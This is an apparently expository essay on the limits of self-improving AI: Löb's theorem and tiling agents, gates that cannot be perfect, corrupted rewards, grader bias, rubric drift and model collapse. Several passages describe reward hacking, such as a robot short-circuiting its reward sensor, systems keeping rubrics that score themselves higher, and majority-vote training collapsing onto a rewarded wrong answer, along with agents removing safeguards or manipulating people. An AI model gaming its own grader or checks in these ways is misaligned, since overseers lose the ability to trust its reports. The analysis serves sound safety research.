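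Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) consider self-modifying agents more generally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, and conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. Such an agent has no reason to swap a difficult goal for an easy one, because the swap would be a loss by its current goal. But it will also protect a mistaken goal for the same reason.

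### What Gödel and Löb proved

Schmidhuber named his machine after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how a formal system can make statements about its own proofs. Let $T$ be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check, and suppose it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Proofs are strings of symbols, which numbers can encode, so $T$ can express the claim "$T$ proves $P$", written $\Box P$. $T \vdash P$ means that $T$ does prove $P$, and $\bot$ stands for a contradiction such as $0=1$.

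Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that

$$\text{if } T \text{ is consistent, then } T \nvdash \neg\Box\bot.$$

A consistent system of this kind can't prove that it is consistent. Such a proof would be little evidence of consistency anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove everything, including its own consistency. A proof from a different system can be more informative. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, using a principle that can't be proved from those axioms. Anyone who doubted arithmetic could then ask what supports the principle, as the ancient sceptics would have done.

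In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a more general theorem:

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

The formula $\Box P \rightarrow P$ means "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true". By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this formula only when it also proves $P$, in which case the formula adds nothing. This limit may be surprising, because the formula means only that $T$ is reliable about $P$.

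Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$, and let $T'$ be $T$ with the added axiom that $P$ is false. Then $T'$ proves that $T$ doesn't prove $P$. Since $T'$ is inconsistent exactly when $T$ proves $P$, $T'$ thereby proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do this, so $T'$ is inconsistent and $T$ proves $P$.

### A successor that its builder can't approve

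Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in a 2013 draft paper how Löb's theorem affects an agent that builds its own successor. They were interested in agents that approve successors very like themselves, with the same goals, and called them "tiling" agents because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Imagine an agent that takes an action $b$ only if it has proved in $T$ that $b$ leads to its goal $G$, or $b \rightarrow G$ for short. It is considering whether to build a successor with the same goal, the same $T$ and the same rule for choosing actions. If it could list everything the successor would ever do, it could check each action. But a successor worth building will meet new situations and find proofs that its builder hasn't found. The agent therefore needs a general argument:

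1. The successor will take an action $b$ only if it has proved $b \rightarrow G$ in $T$.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will lead to the goal.

To use step 2, the agent needs $T$ to prove $\Box(b \rightarrow G) \rightarrow (b \rightarrow G)$ for every action $b$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can do this only if it already proves $b \rightarrow G$ for every action, including bad ones, which would make $T$ useless for choosing between actions. The agent therefore can't use this argument to approve the successor, even if it is an exact copy of the agent.

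The simplest repair gives the builder a stronger logic than its successor. Let $T_0$ be $T$, and form $T_{n+1}$ by adding to $T_n$ the axiom $\Box_n P \rightarrow P$ for every $P$, where $\Box_n$ means provability in $T_n$. An agent that reasons in $T_1$ can then trust one that reasons in $T_0$, but not another that reasons in $T_1$, because Löb's theorem applies to $T_1$ as well. An agent that starts with $T_{100}$ can approve a successor with $T_{99}$, which can approve one with $T_{98}$, but the hundredth successor reasons in $T_0$ and can't approve another. Each successor can also prove less than its builder, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

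None of this contradicts Schmidhuber's theorem, which covers only rewrites the machine has proved useful. Löb's theorem restricts which proofs the machine can find. The machine may be able to speed up a subroutine without general trust in $T$, as long as the subroutine still computes the same thing. It probably needs that trust to hand control to a redesigned program that will act on its own proofs.

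Yudkowsky wanted proof despite these difficulties because he was thinking of long chains of changes. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his post introducing the paper, he argues that each change shouldn't bring an independent chance of catastrophe. If a test lets through a ruinous change once in 1,000 times, the chance of at least one such mistake over 1,000 independent changes is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Proofs from the same axioms can all fail together if an axiom is false, but the risk doesn't grow with every step.

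He admits that the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compares it to working out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, which someone should be able to do before trying to build a practical chess program. A commenter objected that there were so many possible designs for advanced AI that work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant. This objection looks fairly strong for present systems. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), practical successors of the Gödel machine have replaced proof with statistical estimates, and an agent that doesn't require proof never meets the obstacle.

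### Trust without proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to stop the logic from weakening at each step, but unlimited trust can cause a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button, with no deadline. It can leave the button alone today if it can prove that its successor will get the button pressed. The successor can reason the same way tomorrow, and so can every successor after that. Nobody ever presses the button, so the logic has let each agent prove something false.

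Scott Garrabrant and colleagues replaced proof with probability in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as a separate theorem prover produces results. For example, a sensible probability that a distant digit of pi is a 7 is about 10% before anyone has calculated it. Each probability serves as the market price of a contract that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

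From this condition they derived a property called self-trust. Let $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ be the algorithm's probability for statement $\varphi$ on day $n$, and let $f(n)$ be some later day. Roughly,

$$\mathbb{P}_n\big(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p,$$

where $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall disappears as $n$ grows. If the algorithm supposes that its later self will consider a statement more than 95% likely, it already considers the statement at least about 95% likely on that supposition. Otherwise a trader could profit from the predictable disagreement between the two. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the algorithm doesn't claim to have proved that its later self is right. It also becomes steadily more confident that the theorem prover's axioms, if they are consistent, won't produce a contradiction within any number of steps that it can compute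 in advance. But it never becomes certain that they contain no contradiction at all.

This trust is tested against a theorem prover, which keeps settling bets. Its results don't depend on the algorithm's prices, so unjustified confidence loses money. The guarantee is weak in practice because it holds only in the long run, the theorem gives no general limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to be useful. The trust extends to a later version of the same algorithm with more proofs and more time, but not to a redesigned successor. The algorithm also has beliefs but no goals, so the result can't show whether a goal is right.

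Adding goals brings back some of the difficulty. Yudkowsky says the paper's methods don't carry over easily to agents that weigh probabilities, because a probability can go down when an agent learns more, whereas a proof stays valid. Abram Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. He wants to know which of an agent's properties persist over time, because an agent that starts out with safeguards might remove them by modifying itself or by manipulating people.

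### Why no automatic gate is perfect

Most self-improving systems rely on tests instead of proofs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study the component that decides whether to install a proposed change, which they call the gate. It could be a test suite, a reward model or an automatic reviewer, as long as it always reaches a decision. A gate is *sound* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it accepts all of them. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete, but no gate can be both if it must handle every possible program.

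To see why, suppose that the current program prints 0 when it should print 1. Someone proposes a new program $q$, which first runs the gate on its own code and then prints

$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gate accepts } q,\\ 1 & \text{if the gate rejects } q.\end{cases}$$

If the gate accepts $q$, it has accepted a program that is no better than the old one, and if it rejects $q$, it has rejected an improvement. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene allows programs to use their own code in this way.

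Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old. For any particular current program, their result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, according to which no program can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what that program computes. They apply the result to self-improvement and rule out several ways around it.

Any program that only has to find one improvement in a list that contains one, rather than judge every proposal, will also fail on some lists, even if it can read the code that generates them. Adding randomness doesn't help. If a gate that flips coins were wrong at most a third of the time on any proposal, an ordinary program could simulate every possible series of flips and follow the majority, which would make it a perfect gate, and that is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for anyone to construct $q$, but $q$ still exists,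 and a system that proposes changes may learn to predict the gate from its past decisions.

An automatic gate has this limit whether it belongs to the system or to someone else, such as an independent company. Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult people from the theorem, because these aren't programs guaranteed to reach a decision. This exemption doesn't imply that human reviewers make fewer mistakes.

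*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) uses related reasoning to argue that no computable procedure can soundly and completely certify that an agent has general intelligence, even if the agent runs the procedure itself. It concludes that self-improvement schemes that rely on such self-certification are ill-posed. This follows for schemes that need a perfect certificate, but others could work with good evidence.

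If its axioms are true, the Gödel machine accepts only real improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that gates of this kind, which require a proof before accepting a change, miss infinitely many. A computer could list every improvement such a gate would accept by working through all possible proofs. But no computer can list all the real improvements, because it would sometimes have to establish that the current program will run forever without answering. The gate's list is therefore incomplete, and it would still be incomplete after adding any finite number of the missing improvements.

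### Perfect decisions about a limited score

Time limits remove this obstacle. Suppose the gate runs each program for at most $L$ steps and gives it a point only if it answers correctly within that time. The gate also considers a fixed number of proposals and skips any that take too long to generate. It can then try them all, and will find one that improves this bounded score if there is one. The program $q$ no longer causes trouble, because it would have to run the whole gate to react to the gate's decision. That takes more than $L$ steps, so $q$ would run out of time and score zero.

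The gate is now perfect, but only for the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct an example in which this score rises with every update while the true score, which has no time limit, falls. Suppose the original program can solve all 100 tasks but misses every deadline. Each update makes the program fast at one task and unable to do another.

| Updates accepted | Solved in time (bounded score) | Solved late | Solved in total (true score) |
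|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 99 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The program can get worse because the standard gives no credit for late answers, even if nobody cheats and the gate applies the standard correctly every time. Moser and colleagues suggest using a fixed time limit for everyday decisions and periodically retesting with a longer one, which would reveal the lost tasks. They leave open how fast such drift could grow if the system that proposes changes adapted to the retest schedule. A longer time limit also wouldn't reveal that the tasks were the wrong ones.

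### When the reward signal may be wrong

A time limit is at least a known fault. A system may also receive scores that are wrong in ways it doesn't know about. Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues studied this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, each state $s$ of the world has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$, but the agent sees only

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big),$$

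where $C_s$ may leave the reward as it is or corrupt it. One of their examples is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reward. In the robot's records, a broken sensor looks the same as an excellent place to stand.

Without further assumptions, more experience doesn't help. If rewards range from 0 to 1, whatever rewards the agent has seen fit both a world where they were all correct and a world where they were inverted, so that an observed 0.9 was really 0.1. A strategy that does well in one of these worlds does badly in the other. A strategy's regret is how far it falls short of the best strategy for the world it is in. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove that any strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible strategy.

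The agent can do much better if it gets information about a state from other states. After an hour in the shower, for example, the robot might see from the hall that the kitchen is still dirty. Suppose that at most $q$ states give corrupt information, and that the agent can learn about each state from at least $2q+1$ different ones. Then the correct reports always outnumber the corrupt ones, and the agent can learn the true rewards. If $q$ is two, for instance, the agent needs five reports about each state, at least three of which will be correct. A single report about a state is enough if the agent knows it comes from a state without corruption.

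Here, a system can find and correct errors in its own scores without anyone telling it which sensor is broken. But this depends on the limit $q$, which the agent can't work out from the reports alone. If three of the five reports share a fault, the majority will be wrong, and the agent will have no reason to suspect it.

### What a fallible gate can do

Moser and colleagues prove that no gate works for every possible program. They point out that this doesn't imply that self-improvement is impossible or that useful gates can't exist. A gate can be wrong about some strange program and still be right about most of the proposals it receives. Even the result about random gates excludes only a gate whose chance of error is at most a third on every proposal, so a gate could still have a much lower error rate on average.

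Suppose 20 of every 100 proposals would raise the true score by one point and 80 would lower it by one. A gate that accepts 80% of the good proposals and 10% of the harmful ones lets through 16 good changes and 8 harmful ones, for a net gain of eight points. The system improves without proving anything. But good proposals may become rarer as it improves. If only 10 of every 100 are good and the other 90 are harmful, the same gate lets through eight good changes and nine harmful ones, and the system slowly gets worse. Measuring the gate's error rate requires outside evidence, as does a system's review of its own rubric.

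The calculation also assumes that every mistake subtracts one point. Later improvements may never make up for a mistake that disables the gate or changes the goal, and Yudkowsky's case for proof is strongest for changes that could do either. For changes that are easy to undo, a system that required proof would probably lose more by missing improvements than it gained by avoiding mistakes.

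## Why a system that grades itself drifts from its target

A gate that sometimes makes mistakes can still do more good than harm. But an improvement loop selects for changes that its grader scores too highly and then builds on them, so the score can move away from the target even when every part works as designed, without any cheating. Self-grading causes only some of this drift, and the simplest kind affects outside graders just as much.

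### The best score is partly luck

Suppose a loop produces 100 candidates. Their values on the target, $u$, follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The errors in their scores, $e$, follow the same distribution and are independent of the values. The loop keeps the candidate with the highest score $r = u + e$. On average that score is

$$\sqrt{2}\times 2.51 \approx 3.55,$$

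where 2.51 is the expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws. Because value and error vary equally, they contribute equally to a high score. The winner's true value is therefore about 1.77 on average, and the other 1.77 is error. Selection has still helped, since a candidate picked at random would have an average value of zero, but the loop reports twice the gain it made.

The real share of the winner's score shrinks as real improvements become harder to find. If the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors are as large as before, the winner scores about 2.56, of which only 0.10 is real.

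Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out the extreme case, in which no proposal is any better than the starting system. The loop accepts a proposal whenever it outscores the current version, and the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The first proposal has a one in two chance of acceptance. The next gets in only if it has the highest of three scores, so its chance is one in three, and so on. With 99 proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is

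$$\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1{100}\approx 4.2.$$

If the errors are normally distributed, the final version scores an average of 2.51 error standard deviations above the starting system, while an unbiased audit would show an average gain of zero. On a test of 100 problems where the system has a 50% chance of solving each one, one standard deviation is five percentage points, so a loop that achieved nothing would show an average gain of about 12.5 points. Its log would also look fairly convincing, with several accepted changes, most of them early, followed by apparent diminishing returns.

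Real loops can do better or worse than this. Scores on shared test problems usually have correlated errors, and if the errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would accept nothing. But the effect shows up in practice. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a project called Athanor, which re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates and found that 19 had initially scored higher than their later average.

An outside examiner with a noisy test would also pick lucky winners, so this problem isn't limited to systems that grade themselves. Anyone who chooses the best of many candidates tends to overestimate the gain if they calculate it from the same scores they used to choose. Testing the winner on fresh tasks removes this bias. A team can also run the same loop with shuffled feedback to see how large a gain selection produces by itself.

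### Reusing the same test

Fresh tasks cost money, so most loops reuse the same test set many times. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reuse creates a problem beyond those of testing many candidates over many rounds. Later proposals respond to earlier results, so they gradually adapt to those particular tasks. Standard corrections for repeated testing assume that nobody used the test results to design the candidates.

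Their method, REUSE, tells the improver which candidate it accepted, if any, but reveals no scores. The test set can then influence the search only through the record of these decisions, and it is possible to count the records that could arise. If the loop has accepted $p$ changes in the $t-1$ rounds so far, with $K$ candidates per round, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible records. REUSE divides a total allowance for error, $\alpha$, among all the comparisons that any record could lead to. Each comparison gets

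$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

These allowances add up to at most $\alpha$, so with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every change accepted during the run is a real improvement on the population of tasks from which the test set was drawn.

REUSE requires more evidence as the run goes on, which is a drawback because gains usually get smaller as a system improves. Suppose $\alpha$ is 5%, each round has eight candidates, the test has 10,000 problems, and a candidate's result differs from the current version's on a tenth of them. By Sun and colleagues' formula, REUSE can reliably detect a true gain of about 1.2 percentage points in the first round. In round 100, after five accepted changes, the gain has to be about 3.1 points. They also show that a broad class of similar rules must increase the required evidence at a comparable rate to stay safe.

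One test of REUSE used a loop in which a language model proposed changes to a program that predicts forest types. Each run had 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. Under other methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were false improvements, compared with none under REUSE. The final programs were about equally good, with REUSE within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. The false improvements evidently did little lasting damage in this experiment, though they might do more where a bad change is hard to undo.

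REUSE's guarantee fails if the test set has already shaped the starting system or the improver, as it might if the benchmark was in a language model's training data. The guarantee also covers only what the grader measures. If the grader gives longer answers higher scores, REUSE can certify a real increase in score even when the answers have only become longer.

### An audit that repeats the grader's mistakes

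A preference for long answers is a bias, and fresh questions don't remove it if the same kind of grader marks them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write a candidate's bias as $b(c)$ and the error of an audit as

$$\lambda\,b(c)+\xi(c),$$

where $\xi$ is the audit's remaining error and $\lambda$ is the share of the grader's bias that the audit repeats. An audit that uses the same grader in the same way has $\lambda=1$, and one whose errors are unrelated to the bias has $\lambda=0$. If the remaining error averages zero for every system the loop might select, then

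$$\text{audited gain}-\text{true gain}=\lambda\,\big[\,b(\text{final})-b(\text{start})\,\big]$$

on average. Only growth in the bias matters. A grader that has always overrated long answers doesn't distort the comparison unless the answers get longer.

Suppose a model loses two points of accuracy during a run, but its answers become longer and more confident, which adds ten points of bias to its score. Ignoring noise, the loop reports a gain of eight points. The audit's result depends on how much of the bias it shares:

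| Share of the bias repeated by the audit ($\lambda$) | Audited change in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +4 |
| 1 | +8 |

If the share is 0.6, adding test questions would narrow the audit's margin of error around a gain of about four points, even though the model has become worse.

Using a different model as the auditor may not help much. In one self-play study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng discuss, judges from other model families, and even a strict panel of three, accepted many of the trained model's errors. Measuring $\lambda$ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as the results of running the code, the judgments of experts whose agreement has been measured, or a fixed set of labelled answers. The comparison should use outputs produced after the optimisation, because a grader may agree with experts on ordinary answers but fail on the unusual ones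 that the loop has found.

When a system grades itself, its answers and its grades are likely to share many errors, because the weaknesses that produced a wrong answer may also make it look right. Suppose a model is trained to favor whichever answer it gives most often. On 60 of 100 questions, it gives the right answer 70% of the time. On the other 40, it gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. Its average accuracy starts at 54%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60% and stops there, because the model now gets the other 40 questions wrong every time. Self-grading improves accuracy here, but it also makes the remaining mistakes harder to find, because the model's answers no longer vary.

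*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) states a related idea in general mathematical terms. A generator produces outputs, a verifier scores them, and an updater changes the system. Improvement is likely if the verifier's scores agree with the outside measure strongly enough to outweigh the noise in generating and scoring. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that doesn't meet it may still improve. When the verifier and generator are nearly the same, scoring is about as noisy as generation, and self-correction typically stalls. Chojecki therefore recommends strengthening the verifier rather than the generator when training plateaus.

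A verifier helps most when it can make different mistakes from the generator. Running a program is usually a better check than asking its author to reread it, even if the author also wrote the test.

### When the standard moves

Bias can also grow because the grader changes. If a system edits its own rubric and its score then rises from 60 to 70, no one can tell from the scores alone how much of the rise came from an easier rubric rather than a better system.

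A simple illustration shows how far a standard could wander. It isn't a measurement of any real system. Let $m_t$ be the number of points by which the rubric has become too lenient by round $t$, with a negative number meaning too strict. Each round changes it by a random step $\xi_t$ with a standard deviation of one:

$$m_{t+1}=m_t+\xi_t.$$

Some steps cancel out, but the spread after 100 rounds is still $\sqrt{100}=10$ points. Now suppose that a comparison with an anchor removes 10% of the accumulated error each round:

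$$m_{t+1}=0.9\,m_t+\xi_t.$$

The spread then settles at $1/\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or about 2.3 points, however long the loop runs. A less frequent check can work nearly as well. If someone resets the standard exactly to the anchor every ten rounds and it drifts uncorrected between resets, the spread never exceeds $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 points.

Assuming random steps may be too optimistic. If the system tends to keep new rubrics that give it higher scores, the rubric will get easier on average. An average shift of half a point per round adds up to 50 points of leniency over 100 rounds. With the 10% correction, the average leniency settles at five points, so a standard can stay somewhat too lenient even when it is checked regularly.

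A system can detect some of this drift without outside evidence if it keeps its old versions. Suppose version 1 scored 50 under the original rubric and version 10 scores 70 under the current one. If the system regrades version 1 with the current rubric and gets 58, only 12 of the 20 points are improvement by that rubric. The other eight come from the change in rubric. The new rubric may be too easy, or it may give credit for something the old one wrongly ignored.

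A system that grades itself needs some answers whose quality it has learned other than by its own grading. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that checking every new grader against a fixed outside reference makes the graders comparable, but not the outputs they go on to grade. Two graders can agree equally well with the reference answers and still grade a new kind of answer very differently. The reference therefore needs examples of what the system produces now, as well as what it produced when the project began.

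A system that can't change its standard doesn't have this problem, even if it grades itself, like the pupil with the printed answer key.

### Learning from one's own output

A model trained to imitate its own earlier text is, in effect, graded on how closely it resembles an earlier version of itself. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, is the best-known warning about this. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to write the training text for the next model, and repeated this for several generations. The models became worse at predicting real text. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was much smaller.

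When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare material disappears first. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's sentences is about an unusual subject, and the next model learns only from a sample of 1,000 sentences. There is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions the subject. If none does, the next model won't learn to write about it, and later models can't recover it from each other's output.

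Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argues that this kind of decline is inevitable if the outside share of the training data shrinks to zero. Besides losing variety, the model's average output wanders. Let $\mu_t$ be that average in round $t$, $\mu_P$ the average of real data, and $\alpha_t$ the outside share. Then

$$\mu_{t+1}=(1-\alpha_t)\,\mu_t+\alpha_t\,\mu_P+\xi_t.$$

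This has the same form as the illustration of a moving rubric, with real data as the anchor. As $\alpha_t$ falls to zero, the pull back towards real data disappears and the random errors $\xi_t$ accumulate. Training several models on one another's output may slow the process, but Zenil argues that they eventually settle on the same wrong picture of the world.

This seems to conflict with the later model by Zenil and colleagues, in which a shrinking outside share could still remove the whole discrepancy, but that model left out sampling noise. If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and every round adds new noise with a standard deviation of one, the spread of the error is nearly six after 100 rounds and keeps growing, because the correction weakens each round while the added noise doesn't.

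The usual reply to Zenil is that developers can keep mixing in real data. He agrees that a constant share of real data, however small, is enough in an idealised model that can represent any mixture of data perfectly. With noise, the size of that share determines how far the model drifts, so a very small share may not be enough in practice.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, offers a stronger reply. Shumailov's group had mostly replaced the old data in each round, but developers could keep all of it and add to it. A simple case shows the difference. Suppose each model only estimates an average, and each round produces an equally large batch of data. If new data replace the old, the variance of the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, round $n$ moves the estimate by only $1/n$ of that batch's random error.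 The total variance, in multiples of the first round's, is then

$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots+\frac1{n^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64.$$

Real data make up a shrinking share of the pool, but the error stays bounded because each new batch has less effect. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression and found the same contrast in experiments with language models. So a vanishing share of real data does not always make the system collapse, although Zenil's argument suggests it does. The outcome depends on how much error each round adds and how much old evidence the system keeps.

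Avoiding collapse is also a smaller achievement than improving. Zenil measures success by closeness to authentic data, such as human writing. By that measure, a model that found better proofs than any person would have moved away from its target. He also argues that a closed loop can't become more intelligent, because processing its own output can't add information about the world. But a chess program has all the rules from the start and still has to work out how to play well. Zenil exempts games and other tasks with an exact, executable check. This exemption is important because a proof checker can turn generated proofs into useful training material by rejecting the invalid ones, even if no person wrote any of them.

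The tasks can also lose variety. Chen, Wang and Qu describe systems that write their own problems and settle on the narrow range that earns a reward, so the part that solves the problems no longer gets anything new. They conclude that completely closed loops, with no outside signal, degrade, but that no practical system has to be completely closed. They also conclude that nobody has established how little outside signal is enough.

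### Questions that are no longer worth asking

Suppose a system has spent decades improving the compression of fax images. Its grader measures file sizes exactly, it tests each change on fresh images, and it has never altered its standard. Each accepted change makes faxes smaller, but hardly anyone sends faxes any more. If the target was to help people send documents cheaply, the standard has drifted from it because people now send documents in other ways and the standard still measures only fax sizes.

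Chen, Wang and Qu call this *frame lock-in* and describe it as "the well-posed wrong question". They argue that a loop can detect most other failures from quantities it already tracks, such as the variety of its outputs. That seems too optimistic about shared errors, since a confident mistake can look like a confident correct answer. But they are right that lock-in is especially hard to detect. All the fax system's records concern file size, and they show steady progress. Its standard can rank two compression methods, but it can't rank compression against another use of the system's time.

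The evidence for lock-in in current systems is thin. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a study in which records of earlier failures helped agents make faster progress on open-ended research tasks, but sometimes kept capable agents from trying a different approach. This resembles lock-in, but the question the agents were working on hadn't become obsolete. In another study, agents rediscovering physical laws in simulations reached the correct answer while defending a mechanism that their own data contradicted. This is weaker evidence, because it may show only that a correct answer is a poor test of understanding.

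Developers can test part of a system's ability to choose research questions. SoundnessBench (Chen, Wang and Qu) contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, along with reviewers' ratings of their soundness. Twelve leading AI models were too optimistic about the proposals, a fault that developers can measure and perhaps reduce. Testing whether a system would notice that a sound and successful line of research had stopped being worthwhile is much harder, because any such test needs a standard for what is worthwhile.

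Easy grading may influence which questions systems work on. In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, the paper that introduced MetaRSI, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted 55 improvement loops across 22 fields. All but two relied on tests or exact answers, simulations, or reproducing a reported result. Eight fields had no loop. Tan and colleagues assigned the categories themselves. AI models contain a fair amount of knowledge about law, history and economics, but work in these fields rarely has an answer that a machine can check. MetaRSI was also tried only on code and on science questions with definite answers. It is reasonable to start where grading is reliable, but people may mistake progress on gradable questions for progress on everything else.

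To detect lock-in, a system needs information that its main standard leaves out, though this information doesn't have to come from a person. The fax system could have tracked how many people still used its software. But someone would have had to decide that usage mattered, and usage can also become the wrong thing to track. People have the same difficulty, and whole professions can keep refining a method after its purpose has gone. They are more likely to notice if they regularly review the purpose using evidence not used in everyday scoring.

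Such reviews conflict with using a fixed anchor to keep the standard from moving. The anchor also ties the system to the question the anchor was built to answer. But if the system can replace the anchor whenever it judges that question outdated, it can also discard an anchor that correctly shows a decline.

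## What happened when systems learned from their own grades

Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments in which a language model's own judgement determined what it learned. In many of them, the model's own score and an outside score eventually diverged, as one would expect if the model's standard drifted. But often both scores rose together first, sometimes nearly as much as when the model learned from correct answers.

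### Marking and revising one's own work

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on a few thousand examples of good answers and good marking, based on human data. The model then wrote several answers to each new prompt, marked them out of five, and learned to prefer its highest-scoring answers to its lowest-scoring ones. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of everyday requests with another model as judge. Its answers had also more than doubled in length, so part of the gain may reflect the judge's bias towards long answers.

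*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Jie Huang and colleagues, had already tested the harder case in which a model must correct its mistakes without being told that an answer is wrong. GPT-4 initially solved 95.5% of a sample from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but its score fell to 91.5% after it reviewed its answers once and to 89.0% after a second review. Some earlier studies had found gains from self-correction, but they had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising.

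Chen, Wang and Qu report that papers on unaided self-correction have since become rare, because nearly all new systems base their critiques on something external, such as the results of running the code. Unaided revision still has some value when a model rechecks explicit requirements, and it can also improve style. In a study of literary translation across nine models, revision mostly helped fluency and terminology, and did less for faithfulness to the original.

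DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, had three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google revise their answers ten times each. By the sixth and seventh rounds, they were changing less than half as much text per round as in the first two, while accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly. In some runs, DeVilling added one outside check in the third round, such as a single calculation, and rewriting rose by 28%. But more rewriting isn't necessarily improvement, and any new fact would probably cause some. The prompt also told the models not to add new information except at that check, so the slowdown was partly built into the experiment. The lack of improvement in accuracy is better evidence, and it is consistent with Huang's result.

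### Rewarding the most common answer

None of these revisions changed the model itself. Reinforcement learning does change it, and allows hundreds of rounds of self-grading. *TTRL* (2025) describes a method that needs no answer key. The model answers a question many times, and a program gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model. People chose the voting rule, but the model's own answers determine what is rewarded. *TTRL* reports that training this way on a test's questions, without their answers, gave results close to those of training on the same questions with correct answers.

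Rewarding a model for matching its own majority vote can work even when the most common answer is often wrong. Suppose the right answer is 7, and eight attempts produce 12 twice and six other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 12, but six of the eight rewards are still the ones an answer key would have given, because those six attempts are wrong and get no reward. This helps only while the wrong answers are scattered, because once training has made the model answer 12 every time, all eight rewards are wrong.

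In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied longer training runs. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already trained heavily on mathematics, and took a vote over 32 answers to each problem. The outside measure was accuracy on three sets of competition problems not used in training. Accuracy peaked at about twice its starting level with each of three training sets, and with two of them the peak essentially matched that from training on correct answers.

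The third training set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. The model's performance on it peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the level reached by training with correct answers. Then its accuracy collapsed while the reward it gave itself jumped. By the end it was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. A longer run on an easier training set collapsed as well.

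*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model that had trained on science questions by majority vote. After 846 training steps, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a question about a spinning wheel. The model could evidently still do the calculation, but its reward depended only on the final answer, and because all its attempts agreed on 0, each earned the full reward.

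This outcome has a theoretical explanation. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a proof that, under simple assumptions, majority-vote training eventually makes a model certain to give its likeliest answer to a question, even if that answer is wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could locate using correct answers to only 1% of the DAPO problems.
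- They collected all the votes from the original model before training began, so that the labels never changed.
- They trained only on the third of the problems where the original model's votes agreed most.

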